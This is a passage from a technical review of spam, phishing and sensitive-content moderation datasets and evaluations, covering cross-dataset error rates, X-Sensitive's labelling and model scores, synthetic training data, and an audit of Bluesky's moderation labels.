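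Founta and colleagues' dataset is closer to what moderators need than an email collection, because it labels spam and abuse from the same platform under one scheme. But each tweet has only one label, so an advert that also insults someone must be labelled as either spam or abuse. An annotator who reads a single tweet can't tell whether the account posted it once or five hundred times. The label therefore reflects whether the tweet looks like spam, which may favour obvious adverts over less conspicuous repeated posts.

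The dataset is now eight years old and, unlike X-Sensitive, has no separate labels for drugs, self-harm or sexual content.

Even data collected from social media may not contain social media spam. Pritom and colleagues describe a set of 25,826 messages that researchers gathered through Twitter between 2018 and 2021, but these are text messages rather than tweets. The researchers searched for tweets in which people had shared screenshots of spam texts, then extracted the texts. This let them find recent spam without access to anyone's phone.

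### Testing on a different dataset

Tang and Li tested how well a spam classifier works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each of the three standard datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives the share of spam that each version missed and the share of legitimate messages that it flagged. Unlike F1, these rates don't automatically change with the proportion of spam in the test set.

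| Trained on | Tested on | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Enron | 1% | 1% |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 15% | 13% |
| Enron | SMS | 0% | 80% |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 2% | 0% |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 19% | 40% |
| Ling-Spam | SMS | 0% | 83% |
| SMS | SMS | 2% | 2% |
| SMS | Enron | 57% | 37% |
| SMS | Ling-Spam | 28% | 82% |

The version trained on Enron caught all the spam texts, but only because it flagged nearly everything. It may have learned what Enron's staff wrote about and treated most other messages as spam. GPT-2, an older language model, had a similar problem and flagged 71 percent of legitimate texts after training on Enron.

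Age can't explain much of this, because all three datasets are old. Error rates rose most between email and text messages, which suggests that either kind of data may not work well on social media posts. But they also rose sharply between the two email datasets. The models processed only the first 32 tokens of each message, little more than the opening of an email, which may have made these results worse.

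### Old training data and newer email

Pajola and colleagues tried to measure how well detectors trained on older data perform on current phishing. They used GPT-4o mini to invent companies and employees, then to write five legitimate and five phishing emails to each employee. The resulting dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German. They tested detectors on the 11,502 English ones.

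The table shows F1 for two of the six kinds of detector. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the logistic regression detector relies on word frequencies.

| Training data | DistilBERT, same dataset | DistilBERT, E-PhishLLM | Logistic regression, same dataset | Logistic regression, E-PhishLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
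| Enron-Spam | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| CEAS (2008) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Chataut (2024) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Toth and colleagues describe the result as a drop in accuracy of up to 40 percentage points. The original paper reports F1 instead, and some of the drops in F1 are larger, such as 72 points for logistic regression trained on Ling-Spam.

Even the better scores are poor. Just over half of the English emails are phishing, so a program that flagged every email would have an F1 of 0.69. The best detector trained on a single dataset scored 0.73, and training on all eight datasets never raised F1 above 0.75.

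The age of the training data is only one possible reason. Many of the older datasets contain ordinary spam labelled as phishing, so the detectors learned a somewhat different task. E-PhishLLM is also entirely synthetic, including its legitimate emails, and may differ from real email in ways unrelated to its age. The Chataut dataset came out in 2024, yet detectors trained on it did about as well as a program that flags everything. Its labels may be unreliable, though, since two language models that did well on the other datasets had F1 scores of only 0.53 and 0.56 on this one.

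Pajola and colleagues asked 30 people with some background in cybersecurity to rate phishing emails from 1 to 5 for how realistic and well written they were. The synthetic emails in E-PhishLLM averaged 3.41, compared with 2.65 for Nazario (a collection that includes more recent phishing), 1.57 for SpamAssassin and 1.45 for Enron. SpamAssassin and Enron may have scored low partly because their labels cover ordinary adverts, which aren't convincing as phishing emails.

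Language models given no training examples did much better on E-PhishLLM. Twelve of the 14 tested had an F1 of at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 0.95. This suggests that teams may no longer need the old datasets to train phishing detectors. But a language model wrote the test emails, which could make them easier for similar models to classify.

Old public datasets are also less reliable for testing language models, which may have been trained on the same emails. Toth and colleagues included 300 emails from private inboxes in their tests. When given only the subject and body, Qwen was less accurate on these than on emails from public datasets, and the researchers suspect this is because it had been trained on the public ones. Gemini did about equally well on both.

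### Human-written and machine-written phishing

In *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten existing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on phishing written by people and by language models. They used data released within the past three years and didn't retrain any of the detectors.

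They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the machine-written data. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and the SpamAssassin filter fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The tenth detector rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of machine writing, because the two sets of data also differ in other ways. Several detectors did badly on both. One of the ten detectors appears to come from *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), which reports 96 percent accuracy. That detector's MCC was between 0.00 and 0.23 on eight of the machine-written sets in the new benchmark. Accuracy and MCC aren't directly comparable, but a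 detector that was nearly always right on balanced data would have an MCC close to 1.

One finding suggests that examples of legitimate messages can go out of date too. Chen and colleagues scored texts for combinations of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. Human-written phishing scored higher than harmless human-written text on all the combinations they reported, but machine-written phishing scored higher than harmless machine-written text on only two of 21. Language models had made the harmless messages more persuasive too, often by more than they had the phishing. If more people use language models to write ordinary email, a filter trained on Enron employees' emails may mistake persuasive legitimate messages for phishing.

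### Spam filters for text messages

Laboratory studies often report that classifiers catch more than 99 percent of spam texts and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of legitimate ones. Salman and colleagues tested spam filters that people can use on their phones or through online services, and none came close to catching that much spam.

The messages came from a collection of about 67,000 texts dated 2012 to 2024, which combines several older datasets with newer reports of scams. The researchers sent texts to three phone apps and submitted them to three online services. They also downloaded 33 open models, but could get only 11 to run. The table shows results for unaltered messages. Seven open models had an accuracy above 80 percent, and the table includes the ones that missed the least and the most spam.

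| System | Type | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | Phone app | 8% | 4% |
| VeroSMS | Phone app | 24% | 13% |
| SMS Shield | Phone app | 27% | 8% |
| Plino | Online service | 17% | 65% |
| OOPSpam | Online service | 69% | 0.5% |
| Spam Hunter | Online service | 85% | 8% |
| Best of the seven | Open model | 9% | 0.6% |
| Worst of the seven | Open model | 32% | 0.3% |

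Every system missed more than 5 percent of the spam, the limit Salman and colleagues had set. Plino caught more than the other two services, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the legitimate messages. All three services were designed for email or general text, which may explain some of their errors. The researchers found no online service built for text messages.

The open models rarely flagged legitimate texts but missed a lot of spam. Salman and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have been too old to include newer kinds of spam. This is plausible because the vocabulary of spam has changed a lot. Pritom and colleagues compared the 2011 collection with phishing texts from 2024 and found that words such as "nokia" and "prize" were typical of the older messages, while "usps" and "package" were typical of the newer ones. Links appeared in 14 percent of the 2011 spam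 and 86 percent of the 2024 texts. But the older spam is mostly British and the newer texts are American phishing, so not all of the difference is due to time.

Salman and colleagues didn't break down their test results by date, so it's unclear whether the filters missed more of the recent messages. The test collection also includes the 2011 dataset, which some of the open models may have trained on. If so, their miss rates on unfamiliar spam could be higher than the test rates.

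The phone apps may also work better in everyday use. Salman and colleagues sent the messages from a new SIM card so that blocklists and the sender's history wouldn't affect the results. This fairly tested how well the apps judge text, but it removed some of the evidence that normally helps identify a spammer. A person whose mobile network blocks bulk senders would probably see less spam than these figures suggest.

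## One dataset for all the categories: X-Sensitive and synthetic alternatives

Most of the datasets described so far cover one category each. Antypas and colleagues built X-Sensitive to cover sexually explicit content, drugs, self-harm and spam under one set of guidelines. It contains about 8,000 English tweets, which are also labelled for two kinds of toxic language. A tweet can have several labels, and tweets with at least one have 1.4 on average.

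X-Sensitive's shared guidelines let researchers compare categories fairly. If a model scores lower on drugs than on insults, the reason can't be that a different team labelled the drug tweets.

### Choosing the categories and finding the tweets

Antypas and colleagues merged and refined the community guidelines of several platforms into seven categories. Annotators disagreed too often about the difference between hate speech and other attacks, so the team combined the two as "conflictual language". The remaining toxic category, profanity, covers swear words and slurs even when they aren't aimed at anyone.

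To find tweets, the team started with lists of seed terms. The drug terms came from Talk to Frank, a British drug advice service. Self-harm phrases came from Reddit posts and earlier research on communities that promote eating disorders. Spam phrases came from tweets that Founta and colleagues had labelled as spam in 2018, plus hashtags such as #follow4follow. The team removed words that rarely had the intended meaning, such as "snow" for cocaine, then expanded the lists in four steps:

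1. They represented each seed term as a word embedding learned from tweets and grouped similar terms into clusters.
2. They read the clusters and kept the relevant ones.
3. They averaged the embeddings in each cluster and found the new words closest to that average.
4. For each new word, they added the words closest to it.

Clustering helps because an average of very different terms, such as nicknames for cannabis and names of painkillers, might not be close to either group. For example, with five clusters, 20 new words per cluster and five neighbours for each new word, the method would suggest up to 600 terms. The team didn't report its settings, so nobody else could reproduce the lists exactly. After the expansion, the team checked the terms by hand again.

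The table shows the size of the lists and the share of tweets in each category. The last column applies those shares to the 2,000 tweets in the test set.

| Category | Seed terms | Keywords after expansion | Share of tweets | Approximate number in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 203 (shared list) | 1,322 (shared list) | 30.4% | 608 |
| Conflictual language | Same list | Same list | 17.3% | 346 |
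| Sexually explicit | Same list | Same list | 9.7% | 194 |
| Drugs | 118 | 519 | 3.9% | 78 |
| Spam | 76 | 767 | 3.4% | 68 |
| Self-harm | 56 | 734 | 3.0% | 60 |

The self-harm keyword list grew thirteenfold, yet self-harm is the smallest category. Many of the keywords probably matched harmless tweets about mental health, because "depression", "mental" and "triggering" are among the words most typical of tweets with no label. These tweets are useful for training, since a classifier has to learn to distinguish talking about depression from promoting self-harm.

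The most typical words also suggest that each category covers only part of its subject. The drug words are "drug", "weed", "cbd", "thc" and "mushroom", so opioids may be rare. All five self-harm words relate to suicide, even though the seed terms included phrases about eating disorders. The spam words include "airdrop" and "solana", which suggest cryptocurrency giveaways. A classifier trained on these tweets may do worse when spammers change topics.

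Antypas and colleagues also mention training a classifier for sexual content on Perspective's scores for more than 50 abuse datasets, but they don't say what they used it for. If it helped select tweets for labelling, the sample would over-represent the kind of sexual content that Perspective recognises, and the results would overstate Perspective's performance on that category.

### Three answers and one label

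The team recruited 523 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them the definitions and 15 labelled examples. At least three people read each tweet and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each category. Hidden test questions helped the team exclude careless annotators.

A tweet received a label if at least one person answered "yes" and nobody answered "no". Antypas and colleagues chose this rule over majority voting partly to capture more potentially sensitive content, but it can have the opposite effect:

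| Three answers | Majority vote | X-Sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no | Label | No label |
| Yes, not sure, not sure | No label | Label |
| Yes, yes, not sure | Label | Label |

If two annotators thought a tweet glorified drug use and the third disagreed, the tweet has no drug label. A model that flagged it would therefore lose precision, even though two of the three annotators would have given it that label.

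The published figures suggest that "not sure" was a common answer, or that the team applied a looser rule than the one it describes. Annotators marked between 25 and 28 percent of tweets as profane, depending on their age, but 30.4 percent of tweets have the label. Under the stated rule, the share of tweets with a label can exceed the share of "yes" answers only if many of the other answers were "not sure". The team planned to release each annotator's answers, which would let other researchers check this or apply a different rule.

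Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 across the categories and 0.56 for whether a tweet was sensitive at all. Antypas and colleagues consider this in line with similar studies, but it is well below the 0.77 that Microsoft's two specialists reached on web pages. The paper doesn't report alpha for each category, so agreement on drugs or self-harm could be higher or lower than the overall figure. Those categories are so rare that they have little effect on the average.

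### A missing thousand tweets and a missing test

The size of the dataset is slightly unclear. Antypas and colleagues give a total of 8,000 tweets but describe training, validation and test sets of 6,000, 1,000 and 2,000, which add up to 9,000. This discrepancy remains in the final version of June 2025. Cardiff NLP, the Cardiff University group behind the dataset, lists about 8,000 rows on its release page, *Sensitive Content*. If the validation and test sets are the stated size, the training set probably contains 5,000 tweets.

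More importantly, the final version omits separate scores for the 1,016 test tweets that share no collection keyword with the training data. A recall of 0.70 on the whole test set could mean 0.70 on both halves, or 0.90 on tweets with familiar keywords and 0.50 on the rest. The claim that the dataset is resilient to changes in keywords is therefore untested.

Antypas and colleagues also describe the mix of categories as realistic, citing an estimate that 5 to 7 percent of the content people see on social media is inappropriate. In X-Sensitive, 49 percent of tweets are sensitive. Their best model had precision and recall of about 86 percent when deciding whether a tweet was sensitive. If those figures describe the sensitive class and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would be only about 28 percent on a feed where 6 percent of posts are sensitive.

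### Scores by category

Antypas and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 355 million parameters, RoBERTa and TimeLM (a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets), and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They compared these with prompted models and three ready-made tools. The "Any" column gives macro-F1 for deciding whether a tweet is sensitive. The "Average" column gives macro-F1 over the six categories and a seventh class for tweets with no label. The other columns give F1.

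| Model | Any | Average | Sexual | Drugs | Self-harm | Spam | Conflictual | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned** | | | | | | | | |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| TimeLM | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| **Zero-shot** | | | | | | | | |
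| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| **Few-shot** | | | | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
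| **Ready-made tools** | | | | | | | | |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.55 | – | 0.76 | – | 0.44 | – | 0.16 | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.72 | – | 0.73 | – | 0.46 | – | 0.63 | – |
| Perspective | 0.70 | – | 0.81 | – | – | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The table leaves out GPT-3.5 Turbo, because its reported averages don't match its scores for the individual categories.

Every kind of system did fairly well on sexual content, probably because many of those tweets contain explicit words. Drugs, self-harm and spam were much harder, and no system had an F1 above 0.65 on any of them.

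A shortage of examples can't be the only reason for low scores. Conflictual language has more than four times as many tweets as drugs and nearly six times as many as self-harm, but its best F1 was only 0.64. Sexual content has far fewer tweets than conflictual language and much higher scores. So collecting more drug tweets might help less than the category's small size suggests, especially if people disagree about which tweets glorify drug use.

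The ready-made tools score low in the "Any" column partly because they lack some of X-Sensitive's categories and sometimes define the others differently.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

In the abstract of the workshop version, Antypas and colleagues report that OpenAI's models "underperform by 10-15% overall" compared with models fine-tuned on X-Sensitive. This is true of some comparisons in the table but not of the strongest one.

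When the task is only to decide whether a tweet is sensitive, zero-shot GPT-4o scores about 10 points below fine-tuned Llama 3, and few-shot GPT-3.5 scores about 15 points below it. Few-shot GPT-4o comes within about 2 points of fine-tuned Llama 3, both on that task and on the average across categories. Zero-shot GPT-4o is only 5 points behind on that average.

Fine-tuned Llama 3's remaining advantage over few-shot GPT-4o comes mostly from profanity and tweets with no label. Averaging the published F1 scores for the four categories that public datasets tend to neglect gives 0.629 for fine-tuned Llama 3 and 0.624 for few-shot GPT-4o. Zero-shot GPT-4o beat the fine-tuned model by 11 points on drugs and about 3 on self-harm, but did far worse on spam.

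The effect of adding examples to the prompt varied by category. For GPT-4o, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.65 on spam but fell from 0.53 to 0.42 on self-harm. Picking the GPT-4o prompt with the better test score for each of the four categories would give an average F1 of 0.667, above the fine-tuned model's, but this is too optimistic because a fair comparison requires picking the prompts on the validation set.

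GPT-4o also received less information than the annotators. The prompts name the categories but don't define them, so they leave out the rule that a tweet merely talking about drugs doesn't count. They also don't specify that spam includes attempts to gain followers and insistent selling. The large improvement on spam suggests that the examples made up for some of the missing definition.

Fine-tuning still has practical advantages. An analyst can run a small model without sending private posts to another company, and TimeLM's average of 0.677 is almost the same as few-shot GPT-4o's 0.679. But Cardiff NLP's collection doesn't include the best model in the paper, only four smaller ones based on RoBERTa. These will probably score closer to TimeLM than to Llama 3.

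Companies may also need to check the licence before training a commercial filter. Antypas and colleagues say they will share the dataset for non-commercial use, but the page for Cardiff NLP's *x_sensitive* lists a licence that allows commercial use.

### Small test classes

About 3.0 percent of the tweets in X-Sensitive have the self-harm label, which is 240 of 8,000 and about 60 of the 2,000 in the test set. If a model catches half of those 60, the 95 percent margin of error on its recall is:

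1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.127

The true recall could therefore be anywhere from about 37 to 63 percent. The margin is about 12 points for spam, 11 for drugs and 7 for sexual content. F1 also depends on false alarms, so its margin will differ somewhat but is likely to be wide for the same reason.

GPT-4o's 3-point lead on self-harm is therefore very weak evidence that it does better in that category. Its 11-point lead on drugs is more likely to be real, especially since both models classified the same tweets, but it could also be partly due to chance. Antypas and colleagues give a single score for each model without a margin of error, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are.

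Uncertainty about the small categories also affects the overall ranking. The average weights all seven classes equally, so a change of about 13 points in one category would cancel fine-tuned Llama 3's lead over few-shot GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score on self-harm changed by 11 points between two prompts.

To reduce the margin of error to 5 points at a recall of 50 percent, a test set would need about 384 self-harm tweets. At the same 3 percent share, the team would have to label around 12,800 tweets for the test set alone, more than X-Sensitive contains in total. Labelling extra tweets that are likely to involve self-harm would be cheaper, but the result would then depend on how the team chose them.

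### Newer models on the same tweets

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models, without fine-tuning, on the validation and test sets. The table gives the share of tweets in each category that the models flagged and the share of harmless tweets that they did not flag.

| Model | Sexual | Drugs | Self-harm | Spam | Harmless tweets left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 84% | 75% | 48% | 76% |
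| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 82% | 52% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 78% | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 80% | 78% | 12% | 70% |

The models caught most of the drug and self-harm tweets, but even the best missed nearly half of the spam. This fits the earlier evidence that spam is hard to recognise from a single message.

The drug figures are much higher than the F1 scores from 2024, but they don't account for false alarms. The two sets together contain about 117 drug tweets. If Gemini caught 84 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the other tweets as drug-related, it would have 98 correct flags and 86 false ones, giving an F1 of about 0.65, the same as GPT-4o's. Precision for each category would show whether the newer models are better.

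When models only had to decide whether a tweet was sensitive, Gemini had an F1 of 0.84 and GPT-5.2 had 0.82, close to the 0.86 of fine-tuned Llama 3. Gemini caught 94 percent of sensitive tweets, compared with about 86 percent for fine-tuned Llama 3, but it wrongly flagged about 24 percent of harmless ones. Fine-tuned Llama 3 wrongly flagged about 14 percent, calculated from its precision and recall. This difference would matter on a real platform, where most posts are harmless.

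The comparison is less certain because Zhang and colleagues included the validation tweets and may have averaged F1 differently. X-Sensitive has also been public since late 2024, so models released after that could have been trained on the tweets and their labels.

### The effect of detailed instructions

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how much definitions help. They labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, many with images, and gave models different amounts of the platform's policy. The shortest prompt contained only the label descriptions, and longer ones added the reasons for the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both.

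Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25 percent and cut the share of posts models flagged by roughly half. If GPT-4o behaved similarly on X-Sensitive, adding the annotators' definitions might have removed many of its false alarms. The evidence is indirect because the models, posts and categories were different.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared written rules with examples of earlier moderation decisions. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with the best selection of examples. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference between the two methods. Using examples took more than six times as long on open models and cost about three times as much on commercial ones.

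Llama Guard, which was trained for safety, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on. It still scored lower when given the full policy. A guard model may therefore need fine-tuning on the platform's own categories, even though it accepts custom definitions in its prompt.

### Other datasets since 2025

ModerationBench, the Bluesky dataset, has the random sample that X-Sensitive lacks, but its labels don't include drugs or spam. Other recent collections have similar gaps.

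*SenBen* (2026) covers sexual content and substances in images. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses OpenAI's set of 1,680 labelled texts and a collection of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, which has a category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) combines toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, but takes its spam from the old SMS Spam Collection. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) merges ten existing datasets into a "unified" benchmark that mostly covers hate and offensive language.

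| Collection | Material | Sexual | Drugs | Self-harm | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Sensitive | Tweets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ModerationBench | Bluesky posts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SenBen | Images | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's texts | English texts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Short videos | Video and text | No | Yes | No | No |
| Beyond One-Size-Fits-All | Existing text datasets | No | No | No | Text messages |

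"No" means the collection has no separate category, so a few relevant examples may appear under another label. The two newer collections with a drug category consist of images and videos, so they could help a platform that moderates those formats but wouldn't replace a text dataset for filtering written posts.

### Synthetic training data

Another way to enlarge rare categories is to have a language model write examples. *ToxiLab* (2024) examines whether open models can do this for hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm and political text, but it doesn't cover drugs or spam.

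The researchers first tried prompts alone, using hate speech and political text. Safety training often interfered. Gemma refused to write hate speech, and at most about 10 percent of two Llama models' attempts were usable. Mistral succeeded at least 85 percent of the time on both kinds of text, but its output could be repetitive.

They then fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts from their hate, violence and sexual datasets. It wrote new harmful examples, and the researchers removed duplicates and added the rest to the existing training data. They trained a small neural network on the combined data and tested it on 2,500 texts per category. The table shows the network's F1. An epoch is one pass through the data used to fine-tune Mistral.

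| Source of synthetic examples | Sexual | Self-harm | Hate speech | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompts only | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, prompts only | 0.63 or 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, one epoch | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, five epochs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| The same, with GPT examples added | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

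Two tables in *ToxiLab* give different figures for GPT-4 on sexual content. The higher figure is identical to GPT-4's score on hate speech, so it may be a copying error.

Fine-tuning helped most with sexual content, where F1 rose by about 30 points. It didn't help with self-harm, probably because Mistral's fine-tuning data contained no self-harm examples. More training on the other categories lowered the self-harm score from 0.59 to 0.54. Adding examples written by a GPT model raised it to 0.79. This is hard to explain, since GPT-4's examples alone had produced only 0.58. The researchers don't say why the combination worked so much better.

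The improvement on self-harm is too large for a small test set to explain. The full self-harm dataset has about 6,000 positive and 8,000 negative texts. If the test set has the same mix, it contains more than 1,000 positives, compared with about 60 in X-Sensitive.

But these results don't show that synthetic examples improve on human-labelled data. The main comparison is between ways of generating text and doesn't include a classifier trained only on the original data. Other teams can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the datasets are proprietary.

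The choice of test data may matter as much as the choice of generator. *ToxiLab* tests classifiers on texts from the same datasets that supplied its human-labelled training data. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, synthetic examples barely improved scores on the company's own traffic.

A team could try the same method with X-Sensitive, using its drug and self-harm tweets to guide a generator. This could produce thousands of extra training examples, but the team would still have only about 60 real self-harm tweets to test the classifier on. Unless the improvement was large, it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

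## Audits of moderation systems in use

Moderation systems in use may not have the same gaps that low scores on research datasets reveal, because companies can train on private data and combine classifiers with user reports and human review. Outsiders can rarely check, because they would need both the posts and the platform's decisions about them. Bluesky, which has nearly 40 million users, is an exception because anyone can download its moderation labels.

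### Bluesky's labels in 2025

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected all 18.3 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service applied in 2025, including 15.7 million on posts and 2.4 million on accounts. The public stream identifies each labelled post but doesn't include its text or images, so the researchers downloaded the posts separately. They recovered posts for 10.7 million labels. The other posts had disappeared or were on servers that the researchers couldn't reach.

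The table covers the ten labels that describe a kind of content. The delay is the median time between a post and its label. Precision is the share of sampled posts that human readers also considered harmful.

| Label | Posts | Posts with text only | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 15 | 5.5 seconds | 1.00 |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 17 | 6.2 seconds | 0.86 |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 6 | 8.1 seconds | 0.94 |
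| Rude | 219,712 | 200,234 | 8.4 days | 0.51 |
| Sexual (figurative art) | 134,942 | 9 | 10.8 days | 0.95 |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 3 | 4.9 seconds | 0.80 |
| Spam | 78,077 | 45,291 | 1.7 seconds | Not tested |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 30,948 | 13.0 days | 0.67 |
| Threat | 11,640 | 9,883 | 10.8 days | 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 223 | 10.2 seconds | 0.92 |

The four sexual labels make up about 94 percent of the total, but only 47 of those 10 million posts were text-only. Bluesky defines "porn", its most common label, as explicit sexual images, so the label doesn't cover erotic stories or written adverts for sexual services.

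The self-harm label should cover text, because its definition includes discussions that glorify self-harm and stories that may trigger readers. Yet only 2 percent of the posts with this label had no image, video or link. This suggests that the service misses most text-only posts of this kind, unless Bluesky's users rarely write them, which seems unlikely.

Singh and colleagues treat a delay of seconds as a sign of automatic labelling and a delay of days as a sign of human review. Bluesky's transparency report largely supports this. It confirms that people apply the rude, intolerant and threat labels, and that they apply 8 percent of self-harm labels. Bluesky therefore labels most sexual and self-harm images automatically, while moderators label hostile text later.

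Unlike posts with other labels, the posts labelled as spam were mostly text and received their labels within seconds. Bluesky must have an automatic method for finding spam, but the audit doesn't describe it. Ninety-nine percent of the posts labelled as spam were replies to other people.

Bluesky has no drug label, but it may still remove drug adverts, since it took down another 214,079 posts under a general label with no stated reason. About 93 percent of those were text only, and most were duplicates. Some of the duplicates could be spam, although the groups of duplicates that Singh and colleagues describe mainly contain violent wishes against politicians and other public figures.

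### Precision and recall on Bluesky

To measure precision, Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7 percent of the posts unsafe.

That figure gives every label equal weight, although Bluesky applied "porn" more than 700 times as often as "self-harm". Weighting the nine results by the number of posts with each label raises precision to about 95 percent, mainly because a typical label is on a pornographic image.

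The 92 percent for self-harm needs a different caution, because Singh and colleagues counted a label as correct if the post was harmful in any way, even if another label would have suited it better. When they later grouped the self-harm posts by subject, one group consisted of posts sharing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. An image classifier can recognise scars without information about how the person got them or why somebody posted the picture.

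The researchers left spam out of the precision test. Most of the spam posts were no longer available, and the groups they found among the rest were largely political activism and humanitarian appeals, which may not be typical. Some of the spam labels were wrong, since Bluesky later withdrew them, typically more than six weeks after the post appeared. Bluesky hides posts with this label by default.

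To estimate recall, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025. They judged 27 to be unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22.2 percent. Because the sample contained so few unsafe posts, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 42 percent. Even at the top of that range, Bluesky would have missed more than half of the unsafe posts.

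Of the 27 posts, Bluesky had caught six of the ten in categories it labels automatically and none of the 17 in categories that rely on human moderators. Moderators usually see a post only if somebody reports it, so a rude reply that nobody reports usually stays unlabelled.

This random sample of 1,000 posts is too small to measure recall for self-harm. Bluesky applied that label to roughly one post in 100,000. Even if it had missed 99 of every 100 self-harm posts, the sample would contain only about one. An auditor would need hundreds of thousands of random posts.

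### Why Bluesky misses some images

Bluesky's automatic image labels come from two programs. Hive, a commercial classifier, gives each image a score for 128 visual classes, such as blood, nudity or self-harm. Automod, a set of rules written by Bluesky, then converts some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 produces the self-harm label. Bluesky published the rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but the rules flagged 311 of the 336 labelled images on which Singh and colleagues ran them.

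For each of those images, the researchers found the most similar unlabelled image among 40 million random posts. The rules flagged 47 of these matches. Two people examined the other 289 and agreed that 36 were harmful.

In 22 of the 36 cases, Hive gave a relevant class a fairly high score that was still below Bluesky's threshold. For self-harm, the typical shortfall was 0.21, so an image might have scored 0.75 when it needed 0.96. A lower threshold would have caught these images, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones, and the audit doesn't estimate how many.

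In the other 14 cases, the only high scores were for classes that Bluesky's rules ignore, such as cleavage, shirtless men and suggestive poses. The researchers thought these images broke Bluesky's policy, but Bluesky may have decided not to put a warning on every photo of a shirtless man, so it is debatable whether these cases are failures.

The drug gap also comes from the rules, because Bluesky's published rules use none of Hive's 15 classes for drugs and other vices. If Hive's drug scores are accurate, Bluesky could start labelling drug images without collecting new training data. It would need another method for text adverts for drugs, because these classes apply only to images.

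### Self-harm in generated images

A second test also suggests that thresholds matter. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, then gave both the original and rewritten captions to five image generators. Eight people labelled a sample of 1,500 images, and at least four of them looked at each image. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma, counting a score above 0.5 as a flag.

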